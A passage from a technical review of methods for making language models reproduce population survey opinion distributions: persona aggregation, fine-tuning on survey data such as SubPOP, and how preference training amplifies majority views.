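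After removing implausible combinations, a model writes a persona for each remaining group and several perspectives that people in the group might hold. The model under test gives an answer distribution for each perspective. The method averages these distributions within each group, then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested their method with four models on 28,763 pairs of countries and questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for naming the country and 0.33 to 0.36 for Modular Pluralism, which uses community-trained models. Across this test and a separate one on health questions, the reduction relative to Modular Pluralism ranged from 8.4% to 26.4%.

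Having several perspectives per group made a large difference. On the questions with individual survey records, limiting Qwen2.5-7B to one perspective per group raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31. The benefit probably doesn't come only from averaging, which flattens overconfident answers and could improve the score without any better understanding of the groups. Where more than 60% of the public agreed on an answer, the method's predictions were about as concentrated as those of other methods. Removing the demographic descriptions while keeping varied viewpoints also made the match worse in most tests.

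Giving every group equal weight worked best, though its advantage over population weights was at most 0.008 on GlobalOpinionQA. Wu and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for larger groups, so population weights gave the worst predictions the most influence. If the subgroup predictions were accurate, population weights should do better, because a real population's distribution is the average of its groups' distributions weighted by size.

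Demographic Pluralism also did better on unseen questions than fine-tuning with Cao and colleagues' method for three of the four models. The exception was Mistral-7B, which scored 0.217 after fine-tuning and 0.292 with Demographic Pluralism (lower is better). The 0.217 was the best score any model achieved on the full set of unseen questions, so training on survey data can still be worthwhile.

### Using disagreement among personas

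*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) also combines several personas, but its method, DISCA, limits part of the adjustment when the personas disagree. In its main form, DISCA handles a choice between two options. It needs the model's scores for both, which some commercial interfaces don't provide.

DISCA computes the gap between the two scores, B minus A, so a positive gap means the model favours B. It does this for a plain prompt and for four personas drawn from a country's World Values Survey data: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and a national average. It runs each prompt with the options in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever option comes first. The consensus is the mean of the four personas' gaps.

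A short calculation shows why disagreement should matter. Suppose the country's true gap differs from the plain prompt's by Δ, and each persona's gap equals the true gap plus independent noise with variance τ². The mean of N personas then has noise variance τ²/N. Moving a fraction γ of the way from the plain prompt's gap to the consensus gives an expected squared error of (1 − γ)²Δ² + γ²τ²/N, which is smallest when

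γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N).

With four personas and Δ = 1, the best fraction is 80% if τ² is 1 but only 50% if τ² is 4. Researchers don't know Δ in practice, and personas that run on the same model are unlikely to make independent errors. DISCA therefore uses the principle but not the formula. It takes four steps:

1. It starts from the consensus, moving back toward the plain prompt's gap if the search in step 2 relies heavily on a few candidates.
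2. It tries random points around the consensus and scores each by how much closer it lies to the personas' gaps than the plain prompt's gap does. Moving away from one persona costs more than moving equally far toward another gains. The weighted average of these points, with more weight on the better ones, gives a small adjustment.
3. It runs the search twice. If the two adjustments differ by d, it multiplies their average by exp(−d²/0.04). Adjustments of 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.2, which shrinks to about 0.07.
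4. After 50 questions about a country, it starts to blend each result with a running average of its earlier results for that country. By question 310 the running average has a weight of 93%.

The main test used moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car can spare only one of two groups. Dao-Sy and colleagues compared how strongly models and people from 20 countries favoured one group over the other based on six attributes, such as age and the number of lives. DISCA reduced the distance between models and people by 10% to 24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the distance fell from 0.454 to 0.346. Prompting Phi-4 with a paragraph describing the country's values instead left the distance almost unchanged, at 0.452.

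The disagreement mechanism contributed almost nothing. The adjustment from steps 2 and 3 was typically 1% or less of the consensus gap on the two models with complete logs. Removing it slightly improved the average result on all seven models. Most of the improvement came from the personas and the running average. On the same two models with complete logs, a plain average of the personas' gaps, combined with the running average, did slightly better than full DISCA.

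Much of the gain wasn't specific to the country. On Qwen2.5-7B, using a random or very different country's profile worsened the distance by only 0.001 to 0.003, out of a total improvement of at least 0.067. On Qwen2.5-14B, the wrong profile worsened it by about 0.02. This is partly because less extreme choices score better on this distance, whichever country is the target. The running average also mixes all six attributes, so late answers depend more on earlier dilemmas than on the current one. This might be acceptable for estimating a country's general leanings, but not for predicting its answer to a particular question.

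DISCA's results on survey questions were mixed. On GlobalOpinionQA, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.367 to 0.319, while averaging the personas' probabilities without a running average gave 0.359. In another test, which used questions with several options, neither method had a running average, and simple averaging beat DISCA. A researcher could reasonably use several personas and skip the search.

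### Side effects when the model is unchanged

These methods leave the model unchanged, and they can't harm its other behavior if the researcher applies them only to opinion questions, in separate conversations. Other users still get the same weights and prompts as before, so the model's arithmetic, factual confidence and refusals stay the same.

The argument fails when the steering also affects other tasks. A correction trained to flatten opinion distributions would also flatten the model's probabilities across the answers to a multiple-choice exam, leaving it underconfident. Opinion questions are sometimes hard to separate from factual ones, because "Are vaccines safe?" can be a survey item or a parent's request for medical information. DISCA had a related problem on NormAd, a test of judgments about social norms in different countries. DISCA improved accuracy when the prompt gave only the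 country, but lowered it when the prompt already stated the relevant value or rule.

A persona in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for every conversation, can affect all of a model's work, not only its stated opinions, because each new token depends on all the text before it. In Lutz and colleagues' writing tasks, personas changed the language and wording of the output. When an English prompt told OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic man, woman or nonbinary person and write that person's self-description, 98.8% of the results were in another language, compared with none in the interview format. Self-descriptions of Black personas often included words such as "resilience" and "strength", which the study links to a stereotype.

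Lutz and colleagues put the personas in the user's message and asked for descriptions of them, which makes this kind of content more likely. The effect on code or medical advice could be much smaller, and reasoning and refusals need separate tests. The smaller Llama models in Kambhatla and colleagues' study often refused to answer as a member of a group.

Liu and colleagues found that the prompt's language can have a similar effect without a persona or a named country. An assistant that replies in each user's language may therefore express different opinions to different users, whether or not its developer intended this. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which prompting in a language other than the target one gave higher benchmark scores, so the language that best matches a population's opinions is not necessarily the best one for other work.

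## Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning trains a model on a group's real survey answers until its own answers resemble them. This adds information about the group, whereas a prompt can only draw on what the model already contains. The researcher needs survey data and a model whose weights can be trained, and hopes that what the model learns from the survey questions will carry over to new ones.

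### One training step

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a prompt that describes a group and asks a survey question with lettered options.
2. The model computes the probability of each letter as the next token, and the software rescales these probabilities to sum to one.
3. The software compares them with the group's real answers and computes a loss, a number that is zero when the two distributions match.
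4. The software works out how each weight in the adapter affects the loss, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The original model stays frozen.

The software repeats this for thousands of pairs of questions and groups. The most common loss is the forward KL divergence, averaged over all the pairs. If p is the share of people who chose an option and q is the model's probability for it, the loss for one pair is

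L = Σ p × ln(p / q),

summed over the options. "Forward" means that the human distribution comes first.

Suppose 60% of a group chose A and 40% chose B, but the model gives A 95% and B 5%. The loss is 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.05), or −0.28 + 0.83, about 0.56. The B term is large because 40% of the group chose B and the model gave it only 5%. The derivative of the loss with respect to each option's score is the model's probability minus the group's share, which is +0.35 for A and −0.35 for B. The update therefore lowers A's score and raises B's, and the derivatives reach zero when the model gives A 60% and B 40%.

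The Wasserstein distance can also serve as the loss. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* found that training with KL divergence or Wasserstein distance gave a similar Wasserstein distance on validation questions. The paper favors KL because it also works when the answer options have no order.

Unlike asking a model to write down percentages, training on letter probabilities directly changes what Liu and colleagues call the model's behaviour, so answers sampled from a well-trained model should vary as people's do.

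### Three training targets

A researcher can train on only the group's most common answer, on answers repeated according to their frequency, or on the full distribution. In the 60/40 example, training on the most common answer sets the target at 100% for A. The loss is then −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gives to A. This is 0.05 for the model at 95/5 but 0.51 for a model that matches the public exactly, and training moves both toward 100/0. The target is the same whether 51% or 99% of people chose A, so the model can't learn which questions divide the group and learns to answer every question as if the group were unanimous.

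With the second target, the researcher might make 50 copies of the question, 30 with the answer A and 20 with B. Each copy pulls the model toward a single answer, but the average pull on A's score is 0.6 × (0.95 − 1) + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0) = 0.35, the same as with the full distribution, so both targets lead to 60/40. The table shows the Wasserstein distance (lower is better) for Llama-2-7B in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*.

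| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| None (persona prompt only) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Answers repeated, 50 copies | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Answers repeated, 100 copies | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |

On OpinionQA, training on the most common answer was barely better than prompting. Training on the full distribution of answers worked slightly better than training on repeated answers, but its main advantage is that one example replaces 50 or 100.

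Raw survey data can be used directly for fine-tuning, with each respondent's answer as one training example. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) trains an adapter for Qwen3-14B on inputs that combine a respondent's profile with a question, and the target is that person's answer. Researchers don't have to group respondents first, so the profile can be as detailed as the survey allows. The sampling temperature still affects the distribution of the model's answers. This study uses 0.6, which would turn a perfectly learned 60/40 split into about 66/34.

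*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested whether training on individual answers restores disagreement. It measured the probability that two answers to the same question from the same group match. In the 60/40 example, two people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while two answers from the 95/5 model agree with probability 0.905. The ratio of the model's probability to the human one is 1.74. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as diverse as people's.

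Skobelev and colleagues trained adapters for four small instruction-tuned models on the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. With fewer examples, the ratio could get worse. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to 1, but its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 early in training before recovering.

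They also proved that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence. In the example, the gap is 0.385 and the limit is √0.56, or about 0.75. The limit is loose, since guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would require a loss below 0.01, but a model can't approach zero loss while its answers remain much less varied than the population's. However, matching the population's diversity doesn't make a model accurate, because a model that reversed the shares to 40/60 would have exactly the right matching probability.

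Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, reports that similar training slightly narrowed the spread of Qwen 3.5 9B's answers to the World Values Survey, from 73% to 68% of the human standard deviation, and that training on preferences narrowed it more. The main tests used greedy decoding, so they would have missed any disagreement the model had learned to express in its probabilities.

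### SubPOP

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* introduces SubPOP, a dataset with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of groups and answer distributions. The training set has 3,229 questions from 53 Pew polls that aren't in OpinionQA. The other 133 questions come from the General Social Survey and are used only for testing.

The researchers removed questions that had more than ten options or depended on an earlier answer. They had GPT-4o lightly reword other questions that made no sense on their own, and used text similarity to look for questions that also appear in OpinionQA. The training set covers 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion. Each group supplies the same number of examples, so Hindus, who made up 0.9% of respondents in one of the polls, count as much as Protestants.

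The prompts used the question-and-answer persona format. The adapters had rank 8 and modified only two weight matrices in each attention layer, where the model relates each token to earlier ones. The researchers tested four base models on about 500 OpinionQA questions and on the General Social Survey questions. The table shows the Wasserstein distance before training, with only the persona prompt, and after training.

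| | OpinionQA, prompt | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Human resample | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

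The paper reports that training reduced the distance between the models' answers and the public's on OpinionQA by 32% to 46% compared with the best baseline, though the averages in its table give 32% to 40%. Llama-3-70B now covers 57% of the distance between a uniform guess and a fresh sample of human respondents, up from about a quarter with the prompt, but it is still three times as far from the public as that sample would be. The models improved about as much on the General Social Survey, so they had learned more than Pew's style of question.

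Results varied by topic. Llama-2-7B's distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on a poll about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on one about guns, which none of the training polls focused on. An average over many topics can therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model will do on a new topic.

Training on a quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement. By extending the trend, the researchers estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B's distance down to about 0.07. Collecting that much data from new questions alone would take more than 60 years at Pew's rate of about 20 of these polls a year.

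#### Groups outside the training data

The tuned Llama-2-7B's answers moved closer to those of all four age groups the researchers tested, although the training data contained no age groups. For Americans aged 65 and over, the distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115. Across all groups left out of training, the model closed an average of 43% of the gap between the prompt's result and a human resample, compared with 47% for the groups it was trained on. The improvement was smallest for Americans whose race was recorded as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

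The model also began to respond to the group named in the prompt. Before training, naming a level of education hadn't steered Llama-2-7B toward that group's answers. After training, the model's answers differed from other groups' answers about as much as the named group's real answers did, even though the training data included only two of the six levels of education.

None of these groups is entirely new to the model, though. The Protestants, Southerners and Republicans in the survey include older Americans, so older Americans' answers are part of the distributions the model trained on. The results support using the method for subgroups of a population that the survey already covers, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work for a population that no survey has reached.

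#### Starting from a chat model

The main experiments started from base models, but the researchers also trained Llama-2-7B-chat, the overconfident post-trained version. On OpinionQA, training reduced the chat model's distance from 0.308 to 0.109, close to the base model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey, its distance after training was 0.148, compared with the base model's 0.121. Training corrected the chat model's overconfidence on questions like those it had seen, but the correction carried over less well to another survey.

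### Country populations

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same loss to train seven models to predict how national populations answer the World Values Survey. The training data covered up to 150 questions in 46 countries. They tested the models on new questions, new countries (including eight in Africa), and both at once. They scored the results as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better.

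Cao and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement depended on the country named in the prompt. They replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, but still compared the answers with the original country's. The table gives averages over all the tests for four of the models.

| | Prompt only | Trained, random country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 |
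| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 |

Across all seven models, between about half and nine-tenths of the improvement remained when the prompt named a random country. So the models mostly learned how people in general answer these questions, including how much they disagree. Naming the right country added a smaller improvement, between 0.015 and 0.037. Even after training, the models' predictions varied less between countries than people's answers do.

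The Llama and Vicuna models generalized much better to new countries than to new questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.881 when African countries were new to it but the questions were not, and 0.777 when only the questions were new. When both were new, it scored 0.783. The three Qwen models showed no such consistent difference. For the Llama and Vicuna models, fine-tuning is therefore more useful for estimating how an unsurveyed country would answer an existing questionnaire than for trying out a new question.

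Llama-3-8B-Instruct was far behind the base version before fine-tuning and slightly ahead of it afterward. In the SubPOP experiments, the chat model remained behind, so neither starting point is clearly better. Shuffling the answer options lowered the tuned model's average score from 0.823 to 0.782, so it had partly learned which letters tend to be popular. Training also raised the model's score for ten countries on a separate survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, from 0.617 to 0.767.

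Fine-tuning on survey answers doesn't work reliably with every model. In Wu and colleagues' tests on unseen questions, it worked well with Mistral-7B, but Qwen2.5-7B's Jensen-Shannon distance rose from 0.394 with a plain prompt to 0.539 after training. Researchers should therefore use held-out questions to compare a model before and after training.

### Improving on a small survey

Fine-tuning a model on a sample of answers to a survey question is useful for that question only if the model's estimate is closer to the truth than the sample, because a researcher could simply report the sample. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) compares the two. It draws between 1,000 and 4,000 respondents from each of five large surveys, trains models on the sample, and treats the full survey as the truth.

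Respondents were divided into groups that shared the same answers to five or six background questions, such as age, sex and interest in politics. Many of these groups are tiny, so their answers in the sample are mostly noise. Distribution Shift Alignment (DSA) reduces the noise in two stages, using information from similar groups.

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on each group's sampled distribution. The second stage pairs groups that differ in one respect, such as living in the countryside or a city. It ranks the answers in each group and measures the difference at matching points, such as the rural and urban medians. It then pools these differences over all such pairs to get a typical rural–urban shift, applies that shift to the larger group's predicted distribution, and trains the smaller group's prediction to match the result. This way, predictions for a group of 12 rural respondents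 can benefit from the answers of 200 similar people in cities.

The Wasserstein distances below are averaged over the five surveys. They are measured in steps between answer options, so they aren't comparable with the SubPOP results.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.808 | 0.951 |
| Sample alone (no model) | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.121 | 0.139 |
| DSA | 0.106 | 0.113 |

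Ordinary fine-tuning, the method used with SubPOP and by Cao and colleagues, was slightly better than the sample with one model and slightly worse with the other. Its estimates were closer to the truth than the sample's for between 48% and 63% of the groups, not much better than chance, while DSA's were closer for 94% to 99%. Huang and colleagues estimate that DSA needs 53% to 69% less real data for similar accuracy, though the benefit became marginal once the sample was large.

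The theory behind DSA assumes that background characteristics act independently, so that moving from the countryside to a city has the same effect on the old as on the young. But real characteristics are often related. If education moved Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions on some question, an average shift would be wrong for both parties. Huang and colleagues found that the method still worked on surveys with correlated characteristics, but they don't know why.

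The comparison doesn't include a conventional regression, which also estimates small groups' answers by pooling data from larger ones, so it is unclear how much of the saving requires a language model. The case for a language model is stronger for questions nobody has asked yet, because there are no answers to fit a regression to. On Cao and colleagues' new questions for familiar countries, DSA reduced Qwen3-4B's distance to 0.058, compared with 0.073 for ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage was smaller for new countries, probably because the shifts between groups differ there.

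### Missing tests of general capability

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* reports no test of general capability, such as MMLU, before and after training, so its results don't show whether the tuned models still reason or recall facts as well as before. Cao and colleagues say their models are suitable only for predicting survey distributions and that their study supports no claims about general-purpose use. Huang and colleagues also report only survey results, although they changed the model's last processing block and the layer that computes token scores, which affect everything the model writes.

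Jo's test on MMLU is an exception to this omission, which matters most to developers who want to change a model's default opinions.

### A simulated citizens' assembly

All the training targets so far came from real people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead used answers produced by another model. They inferred a model's values from its choices between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They considered some of these preferences undesirable and tried to replace them with those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of citizens who deliberate on public questions.

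Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simulated the citizens' assembly. For each question, six profiles were drawn from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and each was assigned at random to the Democrats or the Republicans. The model answered as each of these citizens, choosing one of two outcomes. If four of the six chose the first outcome, the training target for that outcome was 67%. The simulated citizens did not deliberate, although deliberation distinguishes a citizens' assembly from a poll.

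Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,196 of these questions. The loss was the cross-entropy, −Σ p × ln(q), which differs from the forward KL divergence only by a constant and so leads to the same result. The prompts didn't mention an assembly or any group, so the training changed the model's default preferences. To limit collateral losses, they added a second term to the loss:

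Σ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖², summed over the model's layers.

Here x is ordinary instruction-following text, h(x) is a layer's activations in the model being trained, and h₀(x) is the same layer's activations in the original model. The term grows as the two models' activations on ordinary text diverge. Mazeika and colleagues say the term preserved performance, but they give no benchmark scores.

On 2,550 held-out questions, the model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training and test questions used different pairs of the same 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly measured whether the model could rank familiar outcomes consistently. Because the test counted only majorities, it didn't show whether the model had learned how divided the assembly was.

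The more serious problem is that the test answers came from the same simulation as the training answers. If Llama-3.3-70B misrepresents Republicans, the smaller model learns the misrepresentation, and the test counts it as correct. There is reason to expect such errors, because Llama-3.3-70B did no better than random answers in Lutz and colleagues' test of persona prompts. The 90.6% agreement therefore shows that one model can learn to reproduce another's simulation of Americans, but not how closely either model matches real Americans.

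The design of the simulation also affects the target. Assigning everyone to one of two parties leaves out independents. The instructions told the model not to assume that Democrats are far left or that Republicans are moderate, which excludes far-left Democrats and moderate Republicans. Six votes also give a noisy estimate. If the simulated public were split 60/40, a random group of six would produce the wrong majority 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time. Simulating more citizens would reduce this noise but would not correct the model's misconceptions.

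The training method would work as well with votes from real people. Even a small poll on a sample of the questions would show how far the simulated assembly's votes are from public opinion, and whether training on those votes moves the model closer to public opinion or further from it.

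## Preference training and the loss of minority views

Training on survey shares pulls a model toward the population's distribution. But developers often have people's choices between two responses instead. Preference training turns these choices into rewards and trains the model to produce responses with higher rewards. When people disagree, this makes the model give the majority's answer at a rate well above the majority's real share, and the minority's answer can almost disappear.

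### How a small majority becomes a large one

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If 55% of people prefer A, the gap that fits is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The developer then trains the model to maximize its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

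J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability for response y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's. The sum after 1/β is the KL divergence KL(π‖π₀), and a larger β weakens this penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the majority's answer, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out.

To find the optimum, define a candidate distribution

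π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into J gives

J(π) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π*).

The term with Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results.

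With two responses, training multiplies the starting odds by exp(β × gap). For a 55/45 split, this factor is (0.55/0.45)^β, or 7.4 at β = 10 and 55 at β = 20. The table shows the share of answers that would express the majority view.

| Starting share | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 76% | 96% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 55% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

Training reproduces the public's split only if the model starts evenly split and β = 1. A model that already matched the public would move away from it even at β = 1, because the result depends on both the starting distribution and the votes.

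Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, has the same optimum. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers typically set the penalty weight 1/β between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts β between 10 and 100. If a model started out equally likely to give either of two answers, the one preferred by 80% of people would make up 99.9999% of its responses at β = 10.

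Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why people disagreed. Favoring the majority removes mistakes if the 45% misread a response or chose carelessly, but it removes their view if they hold a different one. The votes are identical in both cases, so a reward model can't distinguish the two from votes alone. Slocum and colleagues give the possibility of mistakes as a reason not to insist on exact proportions. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to noise.

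### Base models and post-trained models

Researchers noticed the narrowing in released models before anyone traced it through training. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that post-trained models resembled the American public less than base models did. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of LLaMA, Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-3 on GlobalOpinionQA, with Japan, the United States and Germany as targets. Every post-trained version was further from all three publics than its base counterpart. For Americans, the Jensen-Shannon distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. On a personality questionnaire, the post-trained GPT-3 model came closer to people than the base model did, though Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that it was trained from that base model.

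These comparisons don't isolate preference training, because post-training also includes training on example answers and other changes. Some of the gap may come from measuring answers by the probability a model assigns to each answer letter, which makes post-trained models look especially overconfident.

One post-trained model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, does unusually well on the World Values Survey. When Kambhatla and colleagues asked five models for percentages without naming a group, it scored 86.6% on their alignment measure, while the other four scored between 64.6% and 75.2%. Its post-training had included example answers, DPO and rewards for correct solutions to checkable problems, so preference training doesn't rule out a good match. But it had the lowest score of the five on both other surveys, the Wellcome Global Monitor and OpinionQA, so its World Values Survey score gives no reason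 to expect it to represent people well in general.

A model's answers can also vary less while each answer covers more views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 contested questions, five times each. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers varied. The chat model's answers were more consistent, but most of them presented both sides. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, post-training had replaced distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism. That may suit someone who wants advice, but a pollster can't use such answers to estimate what share of the public holds each view.

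### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Released models differ in too many ways to show what one-sided training does by itself. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, therefore ran the training themselves. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two reasonable actions that represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions:

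- deferring to authority or expecting an equal say
- individual choice or loyalty to a group
- predictability or flexibility
- competition and achievement or care and quality of life
- future benefits or nearer-term commitments
- enjoyment or restraint

One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, for a total of 12 runs per model and training setting. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on Llama-3.1. Some test questions were about work and family, two topics that did not appear in the training.

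Like Santurkar and colleagues, they measured default answers and steerability separately. They defined steerability as the share of questions on which the model picks the right option both when told to follow one side and when told to follow the other, so a model that always chooses the side it was trained toward scores zero.

Llama-3.1's steerability fell from 88% to 0.9% after supervised fine-tuning, and the model chose the trained side by default on practically every test question. The results were almost the same for work and family, so the models had learned to favor one side of a value regardless of topic. Dierking and colleagues call this shift default collapse, and it appeared with all three training methods.

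The effect was smaller when the models answered in their own words. An AI judge rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the side in question. Llama-3.1's default answers moved from 4.0 to 6.1 toward the trained side. When told to argue for the opposite side, it scored 6.3 for that side before training and 5.1 afterward. The trained models could still argue for a view they almost never picked in the multiple-choice test, so the multiple-choice score overstates the loss.

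#### How hard the training pushes

With DPO, nearly every default collapsed at all four values of β, from 0.5 to 20. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 but fell below 25% at β = 20. This is useful for a developer who wants to change a model's default opinions, because light training changed them and left most of the steerability intact.

RLHF gave less consistent results. At β = 5, the models chose the trained side on 52% of questions, barely more than before training. This rose to 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. The effect of β depends on its product with the reward gap, which was typically only 0.08 to 0.50 even when every training label favored the same side, so these values are less extreme than they look next to the worked example. Steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster at higher β, whereas in free text the models trained at low β were the least steerable. The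 multiple-choice results for RLHF are also less reliable, because most of these runs left less than 40% of the next-token probability on the two answer letters.

Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement by reversing the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At β = 1,000, the model's answers matched the trained side on 93% of questions when 25% of labels were reversed, about the same as with unanimous labels, and on 70% when 45% were reversed.

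The 55/45 result doesn't contradict the formula, because the reward models barely learned the majority's preference. Each saw only 219 to 254 comparisons, with one vote per question, and the typical reward gap was at most 0.01 instead of 0.20. The default score also counts only which side gets more probability, so a model that gave the majority view 55% on every question would score 100%, the same as one that gave it 99%. The experiment shows that a majority can determine the default on most questions, but it doesn't measure how far the model's probability for the majority view exceeds the majority's real share.

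#### A test with survey questions

Dierking and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to steering a model toward a population. They took 719 political questions from Pew's American Trends Panel on which more than 65% of very liberal Democrats gave one answer and more than 65% of very conservative Republicans gave the opposite answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1 toward one group's majority answers.

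Before training, the model already gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time, and its steerability was only 46%. Training toward one group raised the share of answers on that group's side to 93%, averaged over the two runs, and lowered steerability to 31%. This loss is much smaller than on CDEval, partly because steerability started lower. In a similar test with atheists and Protestants, steerability fell from 42% to 32%, but that test had only 50 questions.

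All these runs used a single answer as the target, so they provide little evidence about training on a group's full distribution of answers. The SubPOP experiments did train on full distributions, and the models became better at answering as different groups, but the training prompts named the group.

### Failing to recognize a view or declining to express it

A model might fail to take the other side because it can't identify which answer belongs to that side, or because it can but doesn't follow the instruction. Dierking and colleagues separated these explanations with a recognition test. They gave the model the same question and the same description of a value, but asked which option fitted the description, not which one to choose. A question counted as recognized if the model got it right for both sides. If a model passes this test and still can't be steered, it is failing to follow the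 instruction.

On CDEval, recognition and steerability usually declined together. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, and only a small group of questions fit the pattern of a model that recognizes a view but does not express it.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama-3.1 models only on recognition questions, for both sides of each dimension. The table shows the results, averaged over the runs.

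| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDEval, recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| CDEval, steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| CDEval, trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Pew politics, recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Pew politics, steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Pew politics, trained side by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |

Recognition training restored steerability and, on average, mostly left the new default in place, so a developer could give a model one default and still let users ask for another perspective. The one clear exception was the run trained toward short-term commitments, where the trained side's share of default answers fell to 35%. Some models also became worse at writing usable free-text answers, and in the worst case only 21% were valid.

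The evidence that lost recognition causes lost steerability is weaker. The recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so training on one may have taught the models to handle the other. On the Pew questions, one-sided training raised recognition but lowered steerability, which is hard to reconcile with a single cause. A model that can still write in favor of a view also presumably retains some knowledge of it. The most likely explanation is that the training damaged the models' ability to match a described value to one of two options, and that this ability is easy to retrain.

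### Separating the two parts of the penalty

Recognition training makes the model steerable again but leaves its default answers one-sided. To make those answers reflect disagreement, a developer has to change what the training rewards. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different penalty, under which the best policy's response probabilities match people's preferences as the reward model represents them, so a 55/45 split would stay 55/45. The paper recommends this only for questions with no single correct answer.

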